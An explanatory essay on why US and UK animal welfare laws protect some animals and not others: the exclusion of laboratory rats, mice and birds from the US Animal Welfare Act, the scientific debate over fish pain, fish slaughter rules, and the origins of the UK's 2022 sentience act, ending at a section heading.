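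The Senate approved the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In a press release carried by ScienceBlog, *Coalition Urges Senate To Defeat Farm Bill*, a coalition of welfare groups complained that Helms had brought it up without hearings when very few senators were on the floor. The amendment became law on 13 May 2002.

A second Helms amendment led Congress to order a report on what including rats, mice and birds in the Act would involve. Congress gave the job to the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, but provided no money. The Council's staff asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Agriculture to pay, but neither did. The agencies saw no need for the study, since the same law had already excluded the animals, and the report was never written.

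### Birds outside the laboratory

The 2002 amendment also brought some birds into the Act's regulations, almost by accident. The 1989 regulation had listed birds, then the two groups of rats and mice, and then the words "bred for use in research". Without a comma before "bred", the condition applied only to the rats and mice, so all birds were excluded. Helms's text had a comma there, which made the condition apply to birds as well, so a parrot in a zoo or a pet shop was no longer excluded.

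The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the Department that enforces the Act, changed the regulation to match in *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004). The change had no practical effect until the Department wrote standards for birds. It asked for comments in 2004 but did not begin work on the standards until 2020, after a lawsuit over the delay. It proposed them in February 2022 and completed them in 2023, more than fifty years after Congress first added warm-blooded animals to the Act.

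The effects began to show in 2024. Bird breeders were first inspected and licensed that year, according to *Federal Herp and Fish Regulations* (2025), an alert from the reptile keepers' association USARK. Laboratories also had to report their birds for the first time, according to *U.S. Animal Use in Labs Drops Nearly 10% in 2024*, from the National Anti-Vivisection Society (NAVS).

Most of the birds they report seem to be wild. The 2025 figures include more than 10,000 American goldfinches and more than 5,000 cerulean warblers, nearly all in studies that caused little or no pain. The zebra finch is a standard laboratory songbird, but the figures include only 147 of them, presumably because most laboratory zebra finches come from research colonies and fall under the exclusion.

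### The reasons for leaving them out

Opponents of coverage argued from the cost to government, the cost to researchers and the protection that rodents already had.

The Department relied on its own 1990 study to estimate the government's costs. To cover rats, mice and birds, it would have had to inspect about 2,324 research sites on top of the 2,410 it already regulated, at an annual cost of no less than $3.5 million, about a third of its animal care budget. That is a real burden for the programme, though a small sum for the federal government. Cohen doubts that cost was the Department's only reason, because it had lobbied Congress to cut the same programme's budget. For 1985 it asked for $3.65 million, but Congress kept the budget at $4.86 million.

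Helms's $280 million was a separate figure, for the cost to researchers. NABR estimated at the time that breeders produced about 30 million rats and mice a year for American laboratories, so his figure comes to roughly $9 per animal. Paulus-Jagric's account of his speech gives no source for the figure, and nobody wrote the study that might have checked it.

The Department and Helms also maintained that other rules already gave most laboratory rodents adequate protection. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about cost. If most laboratories were already meeting similar standards for their mice, extending the Act to those mice should have been fairly cheap. Both claims could be true if nearly all of the expense came from record-keeping and inspections, as Helms claimed, but then the objection was more to supervision than to treating mice better.

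Not all scientists agreed with the lobby groups. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *The Exclusion of Mice, Rats, and Birds* (2017) lists supporters of coverage that included the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science, Procter & Gamble and Colgate-Palmolive. It also cites a 1999 survey by the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog of members of animal oversight committees at 50 research institutions. More than 73% of these members, who would have had to deal with the extra paperwork, wanted the Act to cover rats and mice, and 69% wanted it to cover pigeons.

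The welfare groups argued that a law on laboratory animals made no sense if it left out most of them, and that Congress had meant to include rats, mice and birds in 1970. Former senator Bob Dole, who had worked on the Act, supported the second point in a 2001 letter, though he was writing thirty years later to the foundation that had sued. The groups also pointed out that many new methods of testing chemicals are designed to replace rats and mice, but the duty to consider alternatives applies only to animals the Act covers.

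The Department, Helms and the research groups did not justify the exclusion by claiming that mice feel less than hamsters or resemble us less. They may have held such views without stating them, but the officials who defended the exclusion in court cited staff and money, even though a scientific reason would have helped their case.

### What covers laboratory rodents instead

The existing protection comes from two sources. One is the Public Health Service policy, which covers all vertebrates, including mice, fish and frogs, in research funded by the NIH and certain other federal agencies. Laboratories accept it as a condition of their grants. The other is AAALAC International, a private organisation that inspects and accredits laboratories that apply to it. The table compares both with the Act.

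| | Which laboratories | Purpose-bred rats and mice | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Act | research facilities using covered animals, public or private | not covered | yearly totals by species, and inspection reports |
| Public Health Service policy | those with certain federal funding | covered | individual institutions' documents, on request |
| AAALAC accreditation | those that apply | covered | nothing, unless the laboratory releases its own report |

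A company or college that takes no such federal money and does not seek accreditation falls outside both, and if it works only with purpose-bred rats and mice, it falls outside the Act as well. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, a review of how laboratories inform the public, describes entire businesses and colleges in this position. No one is required to count the rodents they hold, so the number is unknown.

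Even where the other systems apply, they are weaker than the Act in some ways. Under the Act, government veterinarians make unannounced visits and investigate whistleblower complaints, but they do not do this for mice.

The evidence on accreditation is mixed. A 2015 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that accredited facilities received more citations per animal for violating the Act than unaccredited ones did, though AAALAC disputes this. The Department has said that accredited facilities generally have better compliance records, and gave that as its reason for inspecting them less fully. Even AAALAC does not see accreditation as a substitute for the Act, since it was among the bodies that supported covering rats and mice.

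### How many animals are on each side of the line

Laboratories reported 751,355 animals for the 2025 fiscal year, according to APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026), about 3% fewer than the year before. The total includes 121,381 animals that they kept but did not use. The last column below gives the share of the animals used that went through painful or distressing procedures without drugs to relieve the pain or distress.

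| Animal | Reported in 2025 | Used | Used in pain without relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea pigs | 125,169 | 110,210 | 18% |
| Rabbits | 108,741 | 99,264 | 2% |
| Primates | 106,430 | 60,920 | 2% |
| Hamsters | 65,252 | 61,443 | 26% |
| Birds | 60,984 | 59,826 | 1% |
| Dogs | 42,026 | 37,583 | 2% |
| Cats | 12,632 | 11,358 | 1% |
| House mice not bred for research | 3,642 | 2,940 | 9% |

Guinea pigs and hamsters account for three-quarters of the animals in the last column. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee similar treatment to the animals it covers, even apart from its additional rules for dogs and primates. Scientists may be more willing to leave a hamster in pain than a dog, or they may use hamsters in experiments where painkillers would spoil the result. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations. The category is also crude, since a day without food can put an animal in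 it, while major surgery under anaesthetic does not.

No official count exists of the purpose-bred rats and mice used in US laboratories. In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, Carbone (2021) asked the 30 institutions with the most NIH funding for their numbers. Sixteen supplied them, eleven under state open-records laws. Together, these institutions had used about 5.56 million rats and mice in a year and 39,024 animals covered by the Act, or roughly 142 rats and mice for every covered animal. Laboratories nationwide had reported 780,070 covered animals, so at the same ratio they would have used about 111 million rats and mice. If those rats and mice underwent painful procedures as often as covered animals did, about 44 million of them did so each year.

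The estimate is very sensitive to the rodent share of mammals, which was 99.3% at the sixteen institutions. If the true national share were 99.6%, the total would be 195 million. Carbone puts the lower end of his range at 21 million, although the lowest share he used, 97.3%, gives about 28 million.

NABR called the figure a huge overestimate based on a small amount of data, according to *US rodent numbers row*, a summary by the European Animal Research Association. Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021) pointed out in *#FactCheckNeeded* that sixteen facilities are less than 2% of the American total. Their article appeared on the website of Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments. The group's own estimate is between 11 and 24 million. It assumes that American laboratories use rodents and other species in about the same proportions as laboratories in Britain and other European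 countries where every animal is counted.

Carbone's answer to the low figures is persuasive. He calculates that German proportions would put the US total at about 11 million rats and mice, which would mean that sixteen universities held half of them while using only 5% of the covered animals. He told Salon's *A study that attempts to count the number of rodents* (2021) that he could not be certain of his own number, but that his critics also needed some way to estimate the number of uncovered animals from the number of covered ones.

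His method is weakened more by the kind of laboratory he sampled than by the small number of them. He had no data from private industry or the government's own laboratories. In Germany, rodents make up 97.9% of the animals in basic research but only 76.3% in regulatory testing and routine production. If American companies also use relatively more rabbits, dogs and guinea pigs, a ratio taken from universities will overstate the national total. His figures offer some evidence of this, because the sixteen institutions received about 22% of NIH research funding but used only 5% of the covered animals, so most covered animals must be in other kinds of laboratory. Scaling the 5.56 million rodents by funding instead would give about 25 million for all NIH-funded institutions, before adding industry. This rough check suggests a total in the tens of millions, probably well below 111 million.

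Welfare groups had also been using low numbers. The American Anti-Vivisection Society had used the European method to estimate about 16 million laboratory animals of all kinds for 2011, and it admitted in *Over 110 Million Rats and Mice Used in U.S. Labs* (2021) that Carbone's total was far higher than it had thought. The dispute matters little to the question of which animals get protection, because rats and mice are about 93% of the mammals in American laboratories if they number 11 million and more than 99% if they number 111 million.

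### Likeness, cost and the mouse

The regulations treat some very similar animals differently. Carbone notes that if a scientist traps a wild house mouse and breeds her in the laboratory, the Act covers the mother but not her pups.

The exclusion also applies to only two groups of rodents, *Rattus* and *Mus*. In 2025 laboratories reported 24,226 prairie voles, more than 10,000 white-footed mice, a similar number of eastern deer mice and 6,661 naked mole-rats, all of which the Act covers however they were bred. Most people could not tell a deer mouse from a house mouse, and the two are equally related to humans. Naked mole-rats are nearly hairless and have protruding teeth, so they are unlikely to be covered because people find them appealing. The two groups that Congress excluded are the ones that laboratories use by the million, which is consistent with an aim of saving money and very hard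 to explain by any sort of resemblance to humans.

Mice's physical resemblance to humans may even have made them less likely to be protected. Scientists study mice partly because they have the same organs as we do and many of the same genes and diseases, though mice are also small, cheap and quick to breed. The more useful an animal is as a stand-in for human patients, the more of them laboratories want, and the more it would cost to regulate them.

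The law may also be partly responsible for the number of rats and mice used. In Carbone's experience, scientists and administrators know that using more of the covered species could lead to inspections they would rather avoid. He has no data beyond that experience. If he is right, the exclusion pushes research towards rats and mice, and their growing numbers then become an argument for keeping it.

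Cost explains the exclusion of birds less well. Laboratories use far fewer birds than mice, and for over thirty years the Department excluded all birds, including those in zoos. It may have been put off by having to write standards for animals as different as ostriches and hummingbirds. But birds are also much more distantly related to us than any mammal, and most people find their faces harder to read. Both cost and resemblance could therefore explain the exclusion, and we can't tell from the history how much each mattered.

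Cost explains why research institutions wanted mice excluded, but not why the exclusion was so easy to get. Before the 1966 Act, the House agriculture committee received more than 30,000 letters and cards. According to a history that the Congressional Research Service cites, *Life* magazine got more mail about its article on stolen dogs than about any other it had published. The Department's proposal to go on excluding laboratory rats and mice drew about 1,000 comments, and the Senate made the exclusion permanent by voice vote. The comparison is rough, because few people follow federal regulations or late amendments to a farm bill. Even so, a senator would be very unlikely to propose removing dogs from the Act to save on paperwork. People's familiarity with dogs probably explains the difference in public response.

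### A bill that would add fish but not mice

Some members of Congress have tried to change the Act's definition of "animal". H.R. 6693, a December 2012 bill meant to protect birds, rats and mice, did not become law. The latest attempt, the *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or H.R. 2976, leaves out laboratory rodents. Representative Betty McCollum of Minnesota introduced it on 21 April 2025. She had introduced a similar bill in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended.

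The bill would rewrite the definition to cover warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals, explicitly including reptiles, amphibians, cephalopods and fish. It would also let the Secretary add other animals, possibly including crabs. But it would keep the exact wording that excludes birds, rats and mice "bred for use in research", and would extend the farm animal exclusion to farmed fish.

If the bill passed, American laboratories would have to meet federal standards for zebrafish and octopuses but not for mice. No theory based on resemblance to humans would protect those animals ahead of mice. The exclusion of farmed fish is based on economic use, as the exclusion of farm animals always has been. The bill's sponsors may have left the rodent clause alone to avoid another fight with the research lobby, but the bill contains no explanation.

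USARK raised familiar objections to the bill, warning reptile keepers that the Department would have to write new regulations, then license and inspect the people who breed these animals. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page shows one sponsor, no amendments and no action since the House sent the bill to its agriculture committee on the day McCollum introduced it. The bill will lapse like its predecessor unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

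## Fish: vertebrates with partial protection

Betty McCollum's bill would bring fish into the US Animal Welfare Act for the first time, but British law has covered some fish for more than a century. According to the Scottish Government's *Ascribing sentience to fish*, the Protection of Animals (Scotland) Act 1912 made it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to any captive animal and named fish in its definition. Britain's general bans on cruelty still cover fish, but the laws that set detailed rules for housing, treating or killing animals mostly leave them out.

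### Which laws cover fish

| Law | Does it cover fish? | What people must do for fish |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, UK | yes, once they can feed independently | get a licence for experiments that may cause pain |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006, England and Wales | yes, except in the normal course of fishing | avoid causing unnecessary suffering and look after fish they keep |
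| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | no | nothing |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966, UK | no | nothing |
| EU slaughter regulation (1099/2009) | general duty only | spare farmed fish avoidable pain, distress or suffering |
| Animal Welfare Act, US | no | nothing |
| Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, US | no | nothing |

A-LAW's *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2023) notes that the 2006 Act applies to fish because they are vertebrates. However, section 59 exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. According to Defra's notes, anglers who use livebait or catch-and-release are outside the Act as long as these are normal practices. The exemption would not cover someone who hooked a duck through the mouth for sport and then let it go.

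The 2007 regulations, which ministers made under the 2006 Act, exclude any "fish, reptile or amphibian" from their definition of a farmed animal. *The Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2000* (2000) had already excluded the same three groups from the general requirements for keeping farm animals, as had an EU directive of 1998. So a trout farmer who neglects the fish can be prosecuted, but the detailed schedule on matters such as inspection, records and housing doesn't apply. In 2014 the government's own advisers, the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, asked for similar requirements for farmed fish. The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *The Legal Protection of Farmed Fish vs Terrestrial Farmed Animals* (2022) was still arguing for them.

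The Veterinary Surgeons Act allows only vets to diagnose animals or perform surgery on them. Its definition of animals includes birds and reptiles but doesn't mention fish, and regulators interpret it as excluding them. A person with no veterinary training may therefore treat a sick koi carp, provided they don't cause it unnecessary suffering.

The legal gap between fish and other animals is widest at slaughter. The EU regulation sets out how slaughterers must stun mammals and birds (make them unconscious) before killing them. *Rainbow trout welfare*, a comparison of stunning methods, explains that fish are covered only by the regulation's general duty to spare animals avoidable suffering. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals, which excludes fish, and the slaughter Act applies to cattle, pigs, sheep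 and other livestock. The Department of Agriculture doesn't treat chickens as livestock under the slaughter Act, so they are excluded from it as fish are, despite being warm-blooded.

### What trout do when something hurts their lips

The case for stricter rules depends largely on whether fish feel pain. Scientists distinguish pain from nociception, in which the nervous system detects something harmful, such as acid, heat or a cut, and responds automatically. Nociception can occur without any feeling. When a surgeon numbs an awake patient's arm and operates on the hand, the nerve endings that detect harm, called nociceptors, fire intensely although the patient feels nothing.

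In the early 2000s, the biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues found nociceptors around the lips, gill cover and head of rainbow trout. Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, describes them as identical in their properties to those of mammals. Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014), in *Can fish really feel pain?*, instead emphasize that C fibres, the most common nociceptors in mammals and the ones responsible for excruciating pain in humans, are rare in bony fish such as trout. Trout mostly have A-delta fibres, which Rose and colleagues think help the fish escape quickly.

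Sneddon's team then tested whether an injury changed the trout's behaviour. They injected the lips of some trout with acetic acid or bee venom, both of which hurt people. Other trout got harmless salt water or were only handled. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a later review, describes the results. All the trout breathed faster and stopped eating for a while, but those given acid or venom did so for longer. Some of them also rocked from side to side on their fins while resting on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank. The trout given acid or venom swam as much as the others and did not hide more.

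Sneddon then tested whether a painkiller would change this. She trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, divided them into five groups of five and anaesthetised them all. One group got acid in the lips, one got acid plus morphine, one got salt water, one got morphine alone and one was only handled.

| | Acid | Acid and morphine | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before eating again | about 170 minutes | about 80 minutes | about 80 minutes |
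| Gill beats per minute (52 before treatment) | 93 | about 67 | about 67 |
| Rocking, times per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | none |
| Rubbing lips, times per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | none |

The morphine almost eliminated the odd behaviour. Sneddon concluded that the responses were too complex to be reflexes and that trout probably feel pain. The groups were very small, and the result for rocking only just reached statistical significance. The printed morphine dose is about 3 grams per kilogram of fish, hundreds of times what a vet would give a mouse. Unless that is a misprint, the drug may simply have stupefied the fish, although trout on morphine swam about as much as the others.

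In another experiment, reported in *Novel Object Test*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle put an unfamiliar object into the tank. Untreated trout kept away from it and breathed faster. Trout with acid in their lips stayed near it, as if the injury had taken up their attention, and morphine reduced the effect. This is harder to explain as a reflex, because the injury changed how the fish reacted to an unrelated object.

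Rose and colleagues raise several objections to the original experiment. The trout were hardly affected by large injections that would be agony for a person. They kept swimming normally and were eating again within three hours. If pain made the fish rub their lips, venom should have had the same effect, but only the acid did. If the trout put off eating to protect sore lips, it is odd that they also rubbed those lips on gravel. Acid leaking from the mouth might have irritated the gills and made the fish breathe faster. And when Newby and Stevens repeated the experiment in 2008 without anaesthetic, the fish didn't rock at all, which suggests that the anaesthetic had made the original trout unsteady.

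The failed replication is the most serious of these. But the anaesthetic can't be the whole explanation, since in the morphine experiment all five groups had it and only fish given acid rocked. Rose and colleagues treat undisturbed behaviour, such as normal feeding, as evidence against pain, while holding that disturbed behaviour is no evidence of pain because unconscious animals can behave in the same ways. But if a trout that eats calmly is less likely to be in pain, then a trout that refuses food for twice as long as its neighbours must be at least a little more likely to be in pain.

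### Does pain need a cortex?

Rose had put the more fundamental objection in 2002, in *The neurobehavioral nature of fishes and the question of awareness and pain*. On his view no experiment on behaviour could show that fish feel pain, because they lack the part of the brain that produces it. Key (2015), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, gives the fullest version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

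1. An animal's reaction to injury doesn't show that it feels pain, since animals and people can react in complicated ways while unconscious.
2. In humans, feeling pain depends on certain regions of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.
3. Those regions can produce feelings because of the way they are built.
4. An animal that isn't built in this way, and has nothing that works like it, can't feel pain.
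5. Fish aren't, and have nothing that does.

There is good evidence that complicated reactions can be unconscious. Rats with everything above the midbrain removed still cry out at an injection, try to bite the syringe and lick the spot afterwards. Goldfish without a forebrain flee an electric shock as well as intact fish do, though they are slower to learn to avoid it. This undermines any argument for pain in fish that rests only on their fleeing from harm, but it doesn't show that intact rats or goldfish are unconscious when they react the same way.

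Key also argues that a response to painkillers is weak evidence of pain, because morphine can block signals in the spinal cord before they reach the brain. He cites an experiment in which rats without a working forebrain still licked a paw containing an irritant, but morphine no longer stopped them. In intact rats, then, the drug was probably acting on the forebrain, where Key thinks pain is felt. Nobody knew where morphine acted in trout. If the same experiment on trout found that morphine stopped lip-rubbing only in fish with an intact forebrain, trout would look much more like rats.

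Key bases his claims about the human cortex partly on vision. Magnetic pulses that disrupt signals returning from higher regions to the first visual area can stop people being aware of what they see. He infers that feelings need strong two-way connections between regions, and says they also need four other features: separate regions for different senses, maps of the body or visual field, layers, and small columns of cells that work as units. The pallium, the part of a fish's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, has no layers. Sensory signals seem to spread diffusely through it, and Key found no good evidence of columns or of several connected maps. A fish's midbrain has layers, but he thinks it lacks the long-range connections and evolved for other tasks, such as turning towards a target.

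Birds are a difficulty for this argument because they have no layered cortex like ours, yet few scientists doubt that a chicken can feel pain. Sneddon raised this objection against Rose in 2003, along with the evidence for pain in amphibians. Key answers that birds pass his test because parts of their forebrain act like the layers of the cortex and also seem to have columns and maps.

That answer includes chickens but weakens the case for excluding trout. If a bird's brain can qualify by working like a cortex without looking like one, the test is what a brain can do, and it is much harder to be sure that a fish's brain fails that test. Anatomists once misclassified much of the bird forebrain and found its equivalents to the cortex only on closer study. Much of Key's argument about fish is that evidence of a feature is lacking, as it once was for birds.

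*Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016) restated the case in the journal *Animal Sentience* and drew more than forty published responses, some of them supportive. Seth, a neuroscientist, replied that consciousness in animals other than mammals, if it exists, may depend on different mechanisms. Key's method starts from humans because only humans can report pain, but it can't distinguish the mechanisms that pain requires from those that happen to produce it in humans. Similarly, someone who had studied flight only in birds might wrongly conclude that it requires feathers, though bats fly without them.

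Derbyshire (2016), a sceptic about fish pain, allows in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* that lower brain circuits in fish might support an immediate, "raw" pain. He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that the animal explicitly knows it is having. Raw pain is enough for a law against cruelty, just as we protect newborn babies without requiring them to reflect on their pain.

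Later work has mostly gone against the sceptics. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* cites recordings from trout and goldfish in which a pin prod set off activity from the spinal cord up to the forebrain. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a 2026 review, reports evidence that emotional states in fish depend on forebrain structures that share an evolutionary origin with the mammalian cortex. Rose and colleagues had already objected that a common origin doesn't show that two structures do the same job. That is correct, but it leaves the question open.

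Each side also suspects the other's motives. Brown wrote that some people have a commercial interest in showing that fish don't feel pain, and that sceptics raise the standard of proof whenever new research meets it. Rose and colleagues, several of whom work in fisheries science, called much of the welfare research "mission oriented". From the evidence, it seems more likely than not that trout feel something unpleasant when injured, though how intense it is is very uncertain.

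Both sides argue from resemblance. Sneddon compares the trout's rocking to that of distressed primates and its nociceptors to those of mammals, while Key compares its forebrain with ours. Both use likeness to humans as evidence that an animal can feel, which is different from caring more about an animal because it is like us. The two are easy to confuse, and requiring a human-like cortex can exclude an animal just as effectively as not caring about it because its face is unlike ours.

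### Minutes of pain

If trout do feel pain, the usual ways of killing them are bad. *Economic Feasibility of Implementing Stunning for Farmed Fish in the EU* describes workers leaving fish to die in air, ice or ice slurry, or gutting or bleeding them while they are conscious. Even a short time in air is a severe strain. In an experiment described in *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare*, 88% of trout were alive 12 hours after exhausting exercise. Survival fell to 62% among trout that spent 30 seconds in air after the exercise, and to 28% among those that spent a minute.

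A 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* estimated that a rainbow trout left to suffocate in air suffers about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain (2 to 22 minutes, depending on its size and the water temperature). According to The Independent, chilling the fish in ice slurry may make the suffering worse, because a cold fish uses oxygen more slowly and takes longer to lose consciousness.

The Global Seafood Alliance's *Study measures fish suffering during slaughter* explains that the researchers used the Welfare Footprint Framework to estimate the strength and duration of pain from existing studies, without measuring pain directly. The total therefore depends on the assumption that the trout's struggles and stress responses reflect pain. Someone who accepted Key's argument would put it at zero. The framework is more useful for comparing ways of killing fish, since a slaughter method that leaves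 a trout conscious for 20 minutes is worse than one that takes 2, whatever the intensity of the pain.

The paper also estimated that electrical stunning, done properly, could avert between 1 and 20 hours of moderate to extreme pain for each dollar spent. At 10 minutes of pain averted per trout, that is roughly 1 to 17 cents a fish.

### Why detailed rules came late

The simplest explanation is the number of fish. *Humane stunning or stun/killing in the slaughter of wild-caught finfish* estimates that 0.9 to 2.5 trillion wild fish are caught each year, and that most of those still alive when landed die by suffocation or gutting. Stunning each one on a moving boat would be difficult and expensive. The numbers and the cost can explain why no legislature has tried to require it, and neither depends on how closely fish resemble humans.

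The number of animals killed doesn't explain the gap in protection for farmed trout in England. Britain produces around 17,000 tonnes of rainbow trout a year. The 2025 estimate of 10 minutes of pain per fish, or 24 minutes per kilogram, implies a trout of a little over 400 grams, so the British total is roughly 40 million fish. British farms also produce about 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, and the law requires slaughterers to stun them, with an exemption for religious slaughter. Stunning fish in or near water does need different equipment, and the fish industry may be less able to spread the expense. But if the rules depended only on numbers, they would be stricter for trout than for chickens.

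People also count fish by weight. Trout production is reported in tonnes, and researchers estimate the number of wild fish from the weight of the catch, which is partly why the range of estimates is so wide. Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) puts the country's farmed animals at around 150 million, counting cattle, sheep, pigs and poultry but not fish. Counting by weight is a trade habit and is not direct evidence about the role of likeness. But it makes individual fish easier to overlook, and people might have been slower to adopt it for an animal whose facial expressions they could read.

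Scientific uncertainty about whether fish feel pain is a weaker explanation for their partial protection than it seems. Parliament protected captive fish in 1912, about ninety years before Sneddon's experiments. Defra described vertebrates as demonstrably sentient in its notes to the 2006 Act, and the regulations that excluded farmed fish came into force the following year. Officials could hardly have thought fish sentient enough for a ban on cruelty but not for rules about inspections. Doubt about pain probably mattered more in fishing, where anglers and companies could cite Rose.

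Two of the likely reasons are about resemblance. Fish don't cry out audibly to people, and they have no expression that an untrained person can read. The signs of distress in Sneddon's trout were so faint that someone would have had to count gill beats, or watch for two minutes to see a fish rock once. People's empathy for animals in photographs also fell steadily with evolutionary distance from humans, which puts fish below every mammal and bird. Resemblance in looks and behaviour fits the difference between the trout and the chicken better than cost does, although chickens also benefit from being land animals that people have kept for thousands of years.

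The other is bodily resemblance. England's regulations leave out fish, reptiles and amphibians. This is close to the American line between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals, and neither line follows ancestry. The drafters may instead have been thinking of ordinary livestock, all of which are mammals or birds. In that case the rules follow farming custom, and the protected animals' likeness to humans is a coincidence.

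### England's plan for farmed fish

The gap in slaughter law may now partly close. In its December 2025 strategy, Defra acknowledged that farmed fish have no detailed protection when they are killed and committed to making humane slaughter a legal requirement, subject to consultation. A working group of officials and trout farmers had already been drafting possible rules. The strategy sets out what the government wants to achieve by 2030, according to *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare*, a report in the trade magazine Fish Farmer. The strategy also proposes to ban stunning pigs with carbon dioxide because it causes them pain. The debate over fish is still about whether to require stunning at all, while for pigs it is about which method to use.

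The plan applies to England, but nearly all British salmon farms are in Scotland, which makes its own animal welfare law. It also covers only farmed fish, so it would not affect the trawlers that catch wild ones.

Defra also promised to ask the Animal Welfare Committee, which succeeded the advisers who called for farm rules in 2014, about the welfare of farmed fish before slaughter. The committee's November 2026 workplan lists that review as still in progress (Animal Welfare Committee, 2026). The review covers recirculating systems, which keep fish in tanks on land and clean and reuse the water.

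## The evidence test behind the UK's 2022 sentience act

British law protects trout only in part, but it counts them as animals because they have backbones. Crabs and octopuses don't, so the 1986 law on experiments originally left them out, and the 2006 law on cruelty still does. Parliament's 2022 act recognised crabs and octopuses as sentient after a review of the scientific evidence, so that act should fit best with the theory that protection follows evidence of feeling.

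### The backbone and the octopus

In 2006, Defra limited protection to vertebrates on the grounds that only they were demonstrably sentient. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that scientists had mostly judged sentience by looking for parts of the human brain in other animals. This method works for birds and for mammals, which all have the layered part of the cortex called the neocortex, but it is doubtful for fish. It fails for invertebrates, whose brains lack even the basic division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain.

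Some British laws already covered invertebrates. English transport rules from 2006 forbid transporting any cold-blooded invertebrate in a way that causes unnecessary suffering. Rules from 2015 require humane killing for any animal that has no other protection at slaughter. But nobody could say what these duties meant for a crab without knowing whether crabs can suffer.

In 1993 the UK made an exception in research law by bringing one invertebrate species, the common octopus, under the 1986 Act. The chairman of the Animal Procedures Committee, which advised the government on experiments, had written that the evidence was "insufficient to conclude with any certainty" that cephalopods feel pain, but he thought the common octopus should have the benefit of the doubt. For the next 19 years, British scientists needed a licence to operate on a common octopus but not on other octopuses or squid.

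The rest of the cephalopods gained protection through EU law. In 2005 a scientific panel advising the EU assessed invertebrates against seven criteria for sentience that a British working party had published in 1991. The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments then covered all cephalopods, and Britain amended its own Act to match in 2012. The panel had also opposed protecting only some kinds of decapod, but the directive left out all of them, including crabs and lobsters. In 2020 British law protected octopuses in laboratories but not in fish markets, and gave crabs almost no protection in either.

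### From a treaty clause to an Act

The 2022 Act replaced Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which required member states to pay "full regard" to animals' welfare when making policy on farming, fisheries, research and some other subjects, "since animals are sentient beings". The article also required them to respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The treaty didn't define sentience or list the animals it covered. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), Jonathan Birch, the London School of Economics philosopher who led the review, told MPs that in theory the article applied to microscopic animals. In practice this didn't matter, because the article had few clear consequences for any animal.

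When Parliament debated the law for leaving the EU, several members tried to copy Article 13 into it. The government refused but said it would consider other ways to recognise sentience. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe what happened next. In December 2017 ministers published a draft bill on both sentience and penalties for cruelty, and a committee of MPs advised them to legislate on sentience separately. The Conservative Party promised new sentience laws in its 2019 manifesto. Article 13 stopped applying in the UK when the Brexit transition ended. In May 2021 the government introduced a new bill in the House of Lords that covered only vertebrates.

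Campaigners had been asking for several years for legal protection for decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns. In 2018 the group Crustacean Compassion published an open letter with more than 50 signatures from scientists, vets and public figures. Almost 60,000 people signed its petition to protect crabs and lobsters under the 2006 Act, and more than 4,200 wrote to their MPs about the new bill, according to the group's *Briefing on Decapod Crustaceans in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*. The group could also point to Austria, Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand, which already protected decapods.

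This campaign is evidence against the idea that people only campaign for animals like themselves. Crabs have no readable face, and hardly anyone has lived with one. But signing an online petition takes much less effort than writing a letter to Congress, as people did about stolen dogs, and 60,000 people is a small share of the British public.

In 2020, Defra commissioned the LSE to review the evidence on decapods and cephalopods. The review came out on 19 November 2021, and the government announced the same day that it would extend the bill to both groups. The Lords made the change on 6 December, and the bill became law the following April. Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, says in LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". The review didn't support a statement that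 strong. Birch and colleagues had looked at only some crustaceans and some molluscs, leaving out snails and oysters, for instance, and they said that nobody could establish sentience in invertebrates beyond reasonable doubt.

The 2022 Act puts duties on ministers and a committee, so adding crabs to it also required nothing of fishers, restaurants or laboratories. Birch and colleagues had also recommended adding both groups to the 2006 Act and decapods to the 1986 Act, which would have put duties on the people who handle the animals. Neither Act covers crabs today. Scientific evidence explains why ministers chose these animals, but avoiding new duties on those people may explain why they put the animals in this Act and not the others.

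Few people openly opposed the principle. Tim Bonner, chief executive of the Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for rural pursuits such as hunting and shooting, told the MPs that science alone should determine which animals the bill covered. He worried instead about how the new committee would weigh animals' welfare against other things.

### Eight criteria

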